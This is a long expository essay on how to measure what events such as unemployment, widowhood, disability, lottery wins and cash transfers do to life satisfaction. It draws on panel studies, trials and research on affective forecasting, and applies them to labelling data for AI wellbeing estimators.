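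The developer knows roughly how much the life satisfaction scale bends. A planner could therefore calculate its totals with equal steps, recalculate them with a range of bends up to a C of about 0.2, and refer the decision to a person if the preferred option changes. Nobody has measured how far the gaps in a ranking model's scores depart from equal steps of wellbeing, so the developer would not know what range of bends the planner should try with those scores.

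## Measuring what an event does to wellbeing

A planner has to know what an action would change, and it can't learn that from a gap between two groups in a survey, even if everyone uses the scale the same way. The 0.70-point gap between employed and unemployed people in the catering example comes from comparing different people, and some of the unemployed may have been less satisfied even before they lost their jobs.

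Let Y₁ be a person's life satisfaction if she loses her job and Y₀ her life satisfaction if she keeps it. Only one of the two ever happens, so a survey compares Y₁ in one group with Y₀ in another:

mean(Y₁ | lost job) − mean(Y₀ | kept job) = mean(Y₁ − Y₀ | lost job) + [mean(Y₀ | lost job) − mean(Y₀ | kept job)]

The first term on the right is the effect of losing the job on those who lost it. The bracket is selection, or how far apart the two groups would have been without the job loss. Suppose the first group averages 6.2 and the second 7.2. If the first group would have averaged 6.9 with their jobs, the effect is −0.7 and selection is the remaining −0.3.

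Selection can also hide a harm. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) discusses the finding that paraplegics are not much less happy than other people. Outgoing, adventurous people may be both happier than average and more likely to injure their spines. If so, the injury reduced their happiness by more than the comparison suggests.

The same problem remains when a survey is repeated for decades but still compares different people. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans from the age of 23. All 16 times satisfaction was measured, those who had never been unemployed were more satisfied than those who had, even in 2016, when only 2% were out of work. Unemployment may have lowered satisfaction long afterward, but people with gloomy temperaments may also have lost more jobs.

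### Following the same people for years

Panel surveys interview the same people every year, so researchers can compare a person's answers after an event with her own answers before it. Clark and colleagues did this with 20 years of a German panel (1984 to 2003) and over 130,000 yearly answers on a 0 to 10 scale. For unemployment they estimated

LSᵢₜ = αᵢ + β·Xᵢₜ + θ₀U0ᵢₜ + θ₁U1ᵢₜ + … + θ₅U5ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

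U0 is 1 if person i has been unemployed for less than a year in year t, U1 is 1 if she has been unemployed for one to two years, and so on up to five years or more. X contains circumstances such as age, health, income and marital status. The person fixed effect, αᵢ, is a separate constant for each person. Estimating it amounts to subtracting each person's average answer over all years from her answer in each year. This removes everything about her that stays the same, including temperament, childhood and any habit of choosing high numbers.

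Fixed effects don't remove anything that changes along with the event. If a woman becomes depressed and then loses her job because of it, the equation will count her depression as an effect of unemployment. Fixed effects also can't correct for people who start to use the scale differently after the event.

If people don't adapt, all the θs should be about equally negative, whereas if they adapt fully, the later ones should be close to zero. The table shows the estimates for unemployment and widowhood, in points of life satisfaction. The row for the year before the event comes from a separate regression.

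| Time | Unemployed men | Unemployed women | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.53 |
| First year | −0.76 | −0.53 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Second year | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Third year | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| Fourth year | −0.67 | −0.49 | −0.09 | +0.10 |
| Fifth year | −0.85 | −0.34 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Later | −0.52 | −0.15 | +0.31 | +0.32 |

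Men hardly adapted to unemployment. Women may have adapted after four years, but only 27 women were in the data in the fifth year of unemployment. The unemployment figures also use people outside the labor force as the comparison group. Men with jobs scored 0.23 points above that group and women 0.02, so moving from a job into unemployment lowered men's scores by about 0.99 points in the first year and women's by about 0.55. The 0.70-point survey gap lies between the two, so selection may not have distorted it much, although the two sets of figures come from different data.

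A planner deciding whether to let the cook go would need to adjust these numbers, because they describe people who stay unemployed and most people don't. Of 1,017 women seen in their first year of unemployment, 333 were still unemployed and in the panel one year later, 138 after two years, 72 after three and 27 after four. Multiplying each year's loss by the share who remained and adding up the five years gives an average loss of about 0.76 WELLBYs. A woman who stayed unemployed for all five years would lose about 2.1. Both figures exclude the effect of lower income, because the equation holds income constant. The first also depends on the assumptions that women who left the panel had found work and that finding work ends the harm. But another analysis of the German panel found that satisfaction stayed lower even after people had found new jobs.

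### Where people recover and where they don't

In the German panel, wellbeing fell by about one point in the first year of widowhood, more than in the first year of unemployment, but most of the loss had gone after two years. This helps to explain why the survey table used for anchoring ranks widowhood as less harmful than unemployment. That ranking could be right over five years even if the reverse is right for the first year.

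Researchers disagree about how fast the loss fades. Richard Lucas, a co-author of the German study, has summarized the panel evidence differently elsewhere. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, he found that people take about seven years to adapt to losing a spouse and about two to get used to being married, and that they don't fully return to their earlier level after divorce, unemployment or disability. A one-point loss that fades evenly over seven years adds up to 3.5 WELLBYs, whereas the first three years in the table add up to about 1.3 for widows. Clark and colleagues had only 123 widowers, and they concluded that people adapt fully because they couldn't reject that hypothesis statistically. A small sample makes that result more likely even if adaptation is incomplete.

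Studies of divorce disagree partly because they use different baselines. Clark and colleagues found complete adaptation, and men who had divorced at least five years earlier were 0.56 points more satisfied than at baseline. But in the four years before divorcing, men were 0.25 to 0.49 points below their usual level, and the equation for later years includes those bad years in the baseline. Lucas compared divorced people with their level before they married and found that they had not fully recovered. A planner would want to compare divorcing with staying in the same unhappy marriage, but neither study does this.

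Disability is the best-known case of incomplete recovery. Lucas followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one before and after they became disabled, for about seven years on each side in the German panel. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, more for some kinds of disability than for others, and then recovered little. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) also used fixed effects but estimated that people recover 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is. Over 20 years, a one-point loss with no recovery adds up to 20 WELLBYs, and one that quickly halves adds up to little more than 10. An estimator that scores only the moment of injury can't distinguish the two. Whether a loss matters less because people have got used to it is a moral question.

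### Who is left in the panel

People drop out of panel surveys, and those an event has hit hardest may be the most likely to leave. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs, and wellbeing falls by 1.5 points for half of them and by 0.5 for the other half, so the average loss is 1.0. If 40% of the harder-hit half and 10% of the other half then stop answering, the average loss among those who remain is 0.9, even though nobody feels any better. A researcher could mistake this change for the start of adaptation.

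Fixed effects correct for some people having been less satisfied all along, but not for the event having hurt some people more than others. Clark and colleagues say they did not address this problem and could only guess how people who dropped out of the survey had adapted. The same problem arises when people leave unemployment. If the people who mind unemployment most look hardest for work, those still unemployed in year four are the ones who mind it least, and the estimates would understate how bad long unemployment is for an average person.

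### Closures and lottery prizes

In a natural experiment, something outside people's control decides who experiences an event, much as a coin toss would. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes a natural experiment on unemployment. People who hate their jobs sometimes quit, so falling satisfaction can cause unemployment as well as result from it. Sonja Kassenboehmer and John Haisken-DeNew therefore studied people in the German panel who had lost their jobs because their company closed, and still found that unemployment made them less satisfied.

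Lotteries do the same for money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month and won no large prize. In the others, everyone had won something, and a further draw on a television show decided how much. The survey invitation didn't mention lotteries.

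An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points (95% confidence interval: about 0.02 to 0.12). The researchers saw no sign that the effect faded, and satisfaction with personal finances seemed to account for most of the effect. The effect would disappear only if people used the response scale in an extremely nonlinear way, far beyond what Kaiser and Lepinteur measured.

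The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. Lindqvist and colleagues also converted the prizes into yearly payments and compared their effects with the differences between richer and poorer people in ordinary surveys. The effect on life satisfaction was about as large as the survey difference, but the effects on happiness and mental health were a third of the survey differences. An estimator trained on such surveys could overstate the effect of money on happiness by a factor of three.

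The Swedish prize results can also be used to price a WELLBY. The Happier Lives Institute's *Using Subjective Well-Being to Estimate the Moral Weights of Averting Deaths* calculates from them that doubling someone's income for 20 years raises life satisfaction by about 0.5 points, or 0.72 points per unit of log income. Using that estimate would raise the UK government's high figure for a WELLBY from £16,000 to more than £40,000.

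This study handled nonresponse better than most. Only 69% of the people contacted replied, but the researchers had tax and population records for everyone. They checked that the size of a prize didn't affect whether people replied, and that its effects on wealth, debt and earnings looked the same with and without the nonrespondents. They also telephoned some of the people who had ignored the letters, and giving their answers extra weight barely changed the results.

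### Randomized trials

In a randomized trial, researchers choose by lot who receives something, so the groups are alike on average beforehand and the difference between them afterward estimates its effect. Researchers can't assign widowhood or disability this way, so trials mostly measure the effects of help. The most evidence is on giving people money.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies, not all of them randomized, of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. An average of about two years after the transfers, recipients' subjective wellbeing was 0.13 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18) and their mental health was 0.07 higher. If a standard deviation is two points of life satisfaction, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is 0.26 points. In one Kenyan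 trial the standard deviation was 2.66 points, which would make the effect 0.35 points. Larger transfers had larger effects. Romero and colleagues (2021) found smaller effects in rich countries (0.067 standard deviations) than in poorer ones (0.115), partly because the programs differed.

How long the benefit lasts matters as much as its size. The Happier Lives Institute fitted a curve to four results from cash transfer trials with GiveDirectly in Kenya and estimated that the effect starts at 0.26 standard deviations and shrinks by 32% a year. With only four data points, the plausible range for that rate was 2% to 53%. With the same starting effect, the total benefit over five years is nearly four times as large at 2% as at 53%. Regular payments may sustain the benefit. *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income* describes a trial of child grants in Zambia.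 After 36 and 48 months, the roughly 1,100 women who received the grant still reported higher wellbeing than a similar number who didn't.

Trials usually question only the person who receives the money. In the first Kenyan trial, researchers interviewed the heads of each household, either a couple or one adult. They didn't directly measure the wellbeing of other household members, who outnumbered the heads nearly two to one. The Happier Lives Institute assumed that each of these members gained 20% to 100% as much as a head, and this assumption accounted for 2.2 of the 5.4 WELLBYs it credited to each transfer. Some studies did measure effects on neighbors. One early study in Kenya found that people nearby felt worse when others received money, but two larger ones didn't.

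Panels can measure effects on other household members better, because many of them interview every adult in a household. A researcher can include a husband's job loss in the equation for his wife's life satisfaction and estimate the effect on her directly. This doesn't work for young children, who don't answer the surveys. For a planner, the effects on others can outweigh the effect on the person concerned, as they do for unemployment in the survey table.

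### How many people a study needs

In a trial with n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. To pass a 5% significance test, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. For a real effect of size d to pass 80% of the time, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that line. So d = 2.8σ√(2/n), which gives

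n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/d² ≈ 63/d² for σ = 2.

The earlier formula for separating two groups by two standard errors, 32/d², gives about half as many people, which leaves only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect on life satisfaction | Points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| First year of unemployment, men | 0.99 | 64 |
| A moderately helpful program | 0.4 | 390 |
| Cash transfer in a poorer country | 0.26 | 930 |
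| $100,000 lottery prize | 0.07 | 12,500 |
| A small improvement | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| One spoiled evening, averaged over a year | 0.0009 | 75 million |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Also asking everyone the question before the trial reduces it somewhat. If the two answers correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first lowers the number of people needed from 390 to about 250. Lindqvist and colleagues managed with far fewer than 12,500 people per group because many of the winners they studied had won several times $100,000. Dropping the 415 prizes above $200,000 would have removed 91% of the variation they relied on.

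These sample sizes are large enough to detect an effect, but setting an anchor takes larger ones. With 390 people per group, an estimated effect of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.68, so a unit based on it could be badly wrong. Narrowing the interval to 0.36 to 0.44 takes about 19,000 people per group. When only significant results attract attention, the estimates people see from small studies are also exaggerated. If the true effect is 0.05, a study with 390 people per group will find a significant benefit only if chance pushes the estimate above 0.28, more than five times the true effect.

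### Events too small for a life satisfaction survey

The result is a short list of measured effects. Panels cover unemployment, layoffs, marriage, divorce, widowhood, births and disability, while lotteries and trials cover money and some kinds of treatment. Panels have also detected the effects of smaller events, such as the break-up of a couple who live apart. In *Dissolution of Non-cohabiting Relationships and Changes in Life Satisfaction and Mental Health*, men's life satisfaction fell by 0.38 and women's by 0.14, and the women had recovered a year later. The list would be longer if it included correlations. In *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?*, McGuire and colleagues cite work on corruption, migration, war and discrimination, but much of that work compares different people or countries.

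Almost nothing on the list looks like the pairs in ETHICS. Yearly interviews record that someone fell ill between interviews, but not whether she heard the news on her birthday or at her wedding. A sour apple has no measurable effect on life satisfaction. A developer could try to estimate the effect of small events by measuring many together, for example by estimating the effect of working 50 late evenings a year and dividing by 50. This assumes that each evening does the same amount of harm.

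Asking people how they feel during such events works much better. Suppose the colleague's spoiled evening makes her feel two points worse while it lasts, and that these ratings also have a standard deviation of two points. A trial that asked people during the evening would then need about 16 people per group instead of 75 million. But the result would still have to be converted into life satisfaction, and nobody has established the exchange rate between the two.

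Day reconstruction and experience sampling already provide many ratings of this kind. Researchers can use fixed effects on them too, comparing how a woman feels on her commute with how she feels at dinner. But people partly choose what they do according to how they feel. Someone who is already cheerful is more likely to go out with friends, so her good evening isn't all due to the friends. National time-use surveys have large samples, and *Job displacement and subjective well-being* uses the American one to study how people who have lost a job feel during their day.

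A catering firm could get closer to a causal answer by assigning unpopular late shifts by lot, then asking both the staff who got one and the staff who didn't, at nine o'clock, how they feel. The same method would work for commutes, meetings, meals and noise, which are common enough to observe and harmless enough to assign by lot. It won't work for eating a detergent capsule or most of the other rare and painful events that fill the scenario datasets.

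## How imagined pleasantness differs from reported experience

Some events are too rare or too painful to assign to people at random, so a developer has to ask either people who have lived through them or people who only imagine them. Most developers so far have asked people who only imagine them. Psychologists use the term "affective forecast" for a prediction of how a future or imagined event would make someone feel. Since the 1990s, they have tested many of these forecasts against what people report after the event.

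### Tenure, breakups and a lost election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be at various times after getting or being denied tenure. Tenure is a permanent post, and professors who don't get it usually have to leave. Former assistant professors whose tenure had been decided up to ten years earlier rated their current happiness.

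| Time since the decision | Predicted with tenure | Predicted without | Reported with tenure | Reported without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 3.42 | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 4.97 | 5.82 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of 2.48 points to their happiness in the first five years. That was nearly five times the 0.53-point difference between former colleagues who had received tenure and those who had not. Their predictions for the next five years were about right, so they foresaw that the effect would fade but not how soon.

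The comparison is weak, though. Only seven people had failed to get tenure in the past five years, so the margin of error on the 0.53 is well over a point. The predictions and the reports also came from different people. Those who would mind failure most may work hardest to avoid it, so the group without tenure may consist mostly of people who minded it less.

Gilbert and colleagues asked 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas to predict how happy they would be in a month if their candidate won or lost. The researchers reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and expected it to fall to 4.07 if she lost, but they reported 5.33 a month later.

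Students made a similar mistake about breakups. Those who had never been through one expected their happiness to be 3.89 two months afterward, but students whose relationships had ended in the past two months reported 5.42, though some of them had probably ended the relationship themselves. Single students correctly predicted how happy they would be in a relationship. Across the three studies, the tendency to overestimate how much an event would affect happiness was moderate for bad events, with a correlation of about 0.4, and at most 0.12 for good ones. A planner that relied on such predictions would therefore put too much effort into preventing harms compared with providing benefits of the same real size.

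### Sunshine and satisfaction

People also misjudge how lasting circumstances affect happiness. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own lives from −5 to +5, and others rated the life of a student who shared their values and interests but attended another of the four universities.

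Life satisfaction differed by only 0.01 points between students in California and the Midwest, after adjustment for ethnicity and other characteristics. Yet Midwesterners expected a student like themselves to be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians expected a difference of 0.64 points. The scale is the same length as a 0-to-10 scale, so an estimator trained on these expectations would predict that moving from Ohio to Los Angeles raises life satisfaction almost as much as having a job does.

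The students were right that Californians liked their weather better, but they mistakenly assumed that this would carry over to satisfaction with life as a whole. They also rated climate as more important to someone in the other region than to someone in their own. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight.

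But life satisfaction may be the wrong standard for judging the students' predictions. Californians were 4.03 points more satisfied with their winter weather, and Schkade and Kahneman believe that the two regions differ in how pleasant they are to live in. People don't think about the weather when someone asks about their lives. Experience sampling might have found that Californians felt somewhat better during the day, in which case the students would have been partly right about feelings and wrong only about life satisfaction.

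### Attention, adaptation and the rest of life

The focusing illusion is one of several reasons why imagined events seem to matter more than real ones. Another is neglect of adaptation, in which people imagine their first reaction to an event and allow too little for the passing of time. People also don't foresee how well they will explain bad news away. Gilbert and colleagues call this failure immune neglect, after a "psychological immune system" that works best when nobody notices it. In the month after the election for Texas governor, before George W. Bush took office, supporters of his opponent, Richards, raised their opinion of him from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, though they had expected no change.

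When people imagine an event, they also forget the rest of life. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a mother imagining how she would feel seven years after the death of her child. She will probably think only of the death, and not of her other child's school play or a new project at work, although such things would fill most of her days. This error is closely related to the focusing illusion, but the remedies differ. Describing the rest of a person's week might remind a rater of what else is in it, but wouldn't necessarily stop the rater from giving a single factor, such as the weather, too much weight.

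A one-sentence scenario almost guarantees a focusing illusion because it gives raters nothing else to attend to, and leaving out the rest of the person's life encourages them to forget it. Whether raters neglect adaptation depends on the event. Eating a sour apple requires no adaptation, but a rater who reads that someone has lost the use of her legs may imagine the day of the accident instead of an ordinary day four years later. Short descriptions also leave raters to imagine the details of the event. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly to a congenital condition or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire.

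Knowing someone in a situation seems to help people judge what it is like. In a smaller survey by Schkade and Kahneman, students who had never known a paraplegic thought that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative put the figures at 20% and 53%. They may have been judging by how that person behaved in company, but they had more to go on than the disability itself.

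### What people expect once the event has happened

The people in these studies were mostly imagining events that hadn't happened to them. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) tested people who had already experienced an event and so were better placed to predict how they would feel. From 1991 to 2004, the German panel asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and how they thought they would feel in five years. The study compared the prediction people made at their first interview after an event with what they reported about five years later. It used fixed effects to remove each person's usual optimism or pessimism.

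They summarized the error as the share of the later change that people failed to foresee:

α = (predicted effect − actual later effect) / (first-year effect − actual later effect)

α is 0 if people foresee their recovery perfectly and 1 if they expect to stay as they are. For widowhood it is (−0.617 − 0.017)/(−1.241 − 0.017), or 0.50. The table gives all effects in points on the 0 to 10 scale, relative to the same people's level more than three years before the event.

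| Event | First year | Predicted for five years later | Reported five years later | Change not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | 50% |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | 33% |
| Job loss when a plant closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | 52% |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | 56% |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | 48% |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | no clear error |

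People expected some recovery but failed to predict a third to a half of it, or more. The errors for disability and marriage are less certain because they are statistically significant only at the 10% level. People who had separated from a partner predicted their recovery accurately on average, and Odermatt and Stutzer found no clear error for divorce either.

Part of the error could come from wrong expectations about circumstances. A widow may expect to stay alone and then meet someone. To separate this from a failure to foresee adaptation, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose situation hadn't changed after five years. Widowed people who still had no partner had underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points, as much as widowed people in general, and people who were still disabled had underestimated theirs by 0.32. They can't have been too pessimistic about finding a partner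 or getting well, so they must have underestimated how far they would adapt. People who were still unemployed had, if anything, slightly overestimated their later satisfaction. The newly unemployed as a group are therefore probably too pessimistic about their chances of finding work. A rater who reads "you lost your job" may make the same mistake and imagine years of unemployment.

Other explanations fit the data less well. The errors did not appear after separation, as they should have if people had copied their answer about the present into the question about the future. The errors were about as large in the roughly one third of questionnaires completed without an interviewer, so widows weren't just trying to avoid giving the impression that they would soon get over their loss. When people rated the previous year again from memory, their ratings after widowhood or unemployment matched what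 they had said at the time, which suggests that the apparent adaptation wasn't just a change in how they used the scale.

These errors can change the order in which events are ranked, which is the worst problem for an estimator that learns from rankings. Of widowhood, unemployment and disability, widowhood was the most harmful in the first year and disability the least. But Odermatt and Stutzer's yearly estimates add up over six years to a loss of about 1.9 WELLBYs for widowhood, 2.2 for unemployment and 2.8 for disability, which reverses the order. The differences are small enough that other data might change them. Still, a rater who thinks of the first weeks would rank these events differently from one who correctly foresees all six years.

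The order also matters when a planner trades one kind of good for another. According to the University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019), a press release about the published study, mistakes are especially likely in such trade-offs because people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. If the catering firm offers the colleague a bonus for working every Friday night, she may overrate the lasting pleasure of the money relative to the evenings with her friends. An estimator trained on how pleasant people imagine bonuses and evenings with friends to be would probably overrate the money too.

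### Comparing two scenarios at once

Raters in the scenario datasets see two situations together, whereas the person in a scenario lives through only one. The behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee calls these joint and separate evaluation. In the 1990s he asked people what they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary, but people who saw only one offered more if it was the intact one. Hardly anyone knows whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary without another to compare it with.

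In 2004, Hsee and Jiao Zhang studied how people predict their happiness by asking them to imagine that they had published a book of poems and sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies. People who considered all four outcomes expected to be happier with each extra 80 copies. When separate groups each imagined one outcome, those who sold nothing expected to be clearly less happy than those who sold 80 copies, but sales above 80 made little difference to the predictions.

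In another of their experiments, people chose between recalling a failure while eating a large piece of chocolate and recalling a success while eating a small one. Most chose the failure and the large piece. But among people assigned to one option or the other, those who recalled a success felt better. The difference in size, obvious when comparing the two pieces, hardly mattered to someone eating only one.

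Raters are prone to this mistake when they rank pairs of scenarios, especially pairs that differ by only a few words. They may rank learning that you have cancer on your wedding day as worse than learning it on your birthday, but a woman who gets the news on her birthday is unlikely to feel better because it isn't her wedding day. Since raters agree easily on such pairs, the pairs that joint evaluation distorts most can look like the clearest in the dataset.

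Hsee and Zhang expect the distortion mainly for differences of degree, such as selling more or fewer copies. Differences in kind, such as selling some copies or none, are noticeable even to someone who knows only one outcome. The distortion should therefore not affect the ranking of a sour apple above a sour detergent capsule.

Developers could reduce the distortion by showing each rater only one scenario of a pair and comparing the average ratings. But if ratings have a standard deviation of two points, they would need about 63 raters per scenario to reliably detect a one-point difference, whereas the ETHICS developers used seven workers to check a pair. The results would also depend again on how each rater uses the scale, because different people would rate the two scenarios.

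Separate evaluation isn't always more accurate than joint evaluation. People can't tell whether a dose of radiation is dangerous from a description of that dose alone, but the dose greatly affects their later health. Some real experiences also involve a comparison, as when an employee discovers what her colleague earns. The choice between joint and separate evaluation also applies when a language model does the rating.

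### How much of the error comes from the question

In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that part of the forecasting error comes from how researchers ask their questions. Someone asked to predict how happy she will be "in general" after losing an election assumes that the researcher wants to know how she will feel about losing. Afterward, the researcher asks how happy she is in general without mentioning the election. Her two answers then differ even if she foresaw her feelings perfectly, because she was answering different questions.

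Levine and colleagues had people predict, and later report, their feelings about an event and their feelings in general, once for an election and once for an exam grade. People accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event itself, and overestimated only how much it would affect their feelings in general. When the researchers made clear what they meant by feelings in general, people overestimated less.

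Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine and colleagues had left many relevant studies out of their review, and that people also overestimate their reactions when both questions are about the event. Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 1998, arguing that if a forecaster doesn't realize how seldom she will think about a lost election, her mistake is real and not a product of the question's wording. They also ran experiments in which students heard bad news, such as an unflattering assessment of their personality, and reported their feelings only minutes later, when they could hardly have forgotten it. Other students who imagined the same news still expected to feel worse than those who heard it reported feeling.

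The German panel provides a further check because its question about the next five years mentions no event. In some years the questionnaire asked about changes in the family immediately before the satisfaction questions. Odermatt and Stutzer found that this made no clear difference to people's predictions, which is evidence against a pure effect of wording. However, recently widowed people are likely to have the death in mind even if the questionnaire doesn't mention it.

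Levine and colleagues are probably right that wording inflates some of the published errors. But that doesn't make pleasantness judgments a good measure of welfare, because people who rate scenarios also answer a question about the event. Suppose a scratch on a new car makes its owner feel three points worse whenever she thinks about it, and she thinks about it for 1% of her waking time over the next month. A rater who predicts a drop of three points has answered Levine's narrower question correctly. But a planner that treats the drop as lasting all month overstates the harm a hundredfold, because the owner's average feeling fell by only 0.03 points.

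Both sides agree that people usually know which events are good and which are bad. Gilbert and colleagues write that most people recognize that a weekend in Paris would be more enjoyable than gallbladder surgery. Rankings of imagined events are therefore most trustworthy for brief events that differ in kind, and a developer may need nothing better for these. They are least trustworthy for lasting changes in circumstances, where surveys have the most data.

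### Letting people who were there supply the labels

People can predict how much they will enjoy an event by imagining it or by asking someone who has experienced it. Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and two colleagues compared these methods in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, then went on it. Some had seen the man's photograph and profile, while others knew only how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel when a peer judged their personality, and their predictions were again more accurate when based on another student's report. Most participants nevertheless believed that they would predict better from a description of the event than from a stranger's reaction to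 it.

A stranger's report helps predict another person's reaction because people react to the same thing more similarly than they think, though not identically. Suppose reactions to an event vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale. A prediction based on one stranger's report will then typically be off by 15 × √2, or about 21 points. Averaging ten reports reduces the error to about 16, and no number of reports can reduce it below 15. Imagining the event gives a better prediction only if its typical error is smaller than that of the reports.

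An estimator that predicts the average reaction gains even more. The average of ten reports is typically within about five points of the true average, and the average of a hundred is typically within about 1.5. But averaging can't correct an error that all the raters make, such as overlooking adaptation.

Where reports of experience exist, a developer should prefer them as labels, ideally with the time since the event. Where they don't, the developer should be able to improve imagined judgments by recruiting raters who know someone in the situation, specifying the period to judge, and reminding raters that feelings change. Odermatt and Stutzer cite experiments by Peter Ubel and colleagues in which asking people to think about adaptation reduced their errors about disability and climate. In the German data, young people expect too much of the next five years and old people too little, so the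 raters' ages would also affect how they imagine the same future.

The speed-dating result is a limited model for collecting labels. The women came from the same university, met the same man and reported on the same five minutes, so they had far more in common than two people who have each "lost a job". A report from a banker with savings may be a poor guide to how a cook would feel about losing a job. People who have experienced an event can also be unusual in ways that affect their answers, as with the adventurous people who injure their spines. Reports collected years later depend on memory. For some events on the scenario lists, most of the people who have experienced them can't answer, such as the small children who make up most of those who bite into detergent capsules.

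## Whether reported wellbeing should count as welfare

Reports from people who have lived through an event are better labels only if they measure what a planner should care about. Disability and chronic illness make this hard to judge, because healthy people call many of these conditions terrible, while people who live with them often report being content. Healthy people may be wrong about what the conditions are like, but people who report being content may also have suffered a loss that their reports don't reflect.

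### The size of the gap

In *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues surveyed 265 people with chronic lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone read a short description of each disease and rated the quality of life it allows, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They also rated their own quality of life.

| | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
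| Rating of the described disease by people with neither | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Patients' rating of their own quality of life | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| The same, for patients whose own condition matched the description | 72.3 | 75.9 |

People with neither disease rated their own quality of life at 82.7, so their ratings imply that lung disease lowers quality of life by 28 points and diabetes by 19. Patients whose condition matched the description rated their own quality of life only about 10 and 7 points below 82.7, respectively. If the groups were otherwise alike, people without the diseases overstated both losses nearly threefold.

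Ignorance of the disease doesn't explain all of this, because patients rated the descriptions too. The published test statistics imply that diabetes patients rated diabetes about 10 points higher than outsiders did, but lung patients rated lung disease only about 3 points higher. The lung patients' rating of their disease was still some 15 points below their rating of their own lives. Even patients seem subject to the focusing illusion when they read a description of their own disease. A developer who asks patients to rate a scenario about their condition may therefore get much lower labels than one who asks them how they are doing.

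Outsiders do even worse at predicting feelings. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 people with kidney failure, most of whom were on dialysis, with a machine filtering their blood for about three hours, three times a week. For seven days, handheld computers prompted them and 49 similar healthy people at random times to rate their mood from −2 to 2. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38. Patients also overestimated the effect of illness, predicting that they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill.

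Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and happier patients might have been more likely to agree. But many of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was about the same as that of the participants.

### Error, adaptation or a different scale

If patients' feelings have truly recovered, outsiders are wrong because they didn't expect the recovery. Alternatively, only the patients' use of the scale may have changed. This does happen. Older people rate their own health higher when the top of the scale means perfect health for someone their age rather than for a 20-year-old, and they seem to assume that easier, same-age standard when none is given.

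Lacey and colleagues tested whether patients simply give higher numbers by asking patients and outsiders to rate 23 other circumstances, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. If they did, patients would have rated everything higher and left the order unchanged. Instead, each group of patients moved only its own disease up the ranking. Lung patients agreed with outsiders about diabetes, and diabetes patients agreed with outsiders about lung disease. This is good evidence against a general habit of giving high numbers. It is weaker evidence about how patients rate their own lives, because a patient could judge dandruff by the same standard as everyone else but judge her own life against those of other patients.

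The Happier Lives Institute adds that people adapt to some events and not to others, a pattern that a general change of scale would not produce. That argument isn't decisive either, since a serious illness might change people's standards more than a layoff does.

Patients could also be reporting that they are happier than they feel. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease that tested this. The researchers told a random half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that it came from a university studying life satisfaction in the area. Both halves reported the same average satisfaction.

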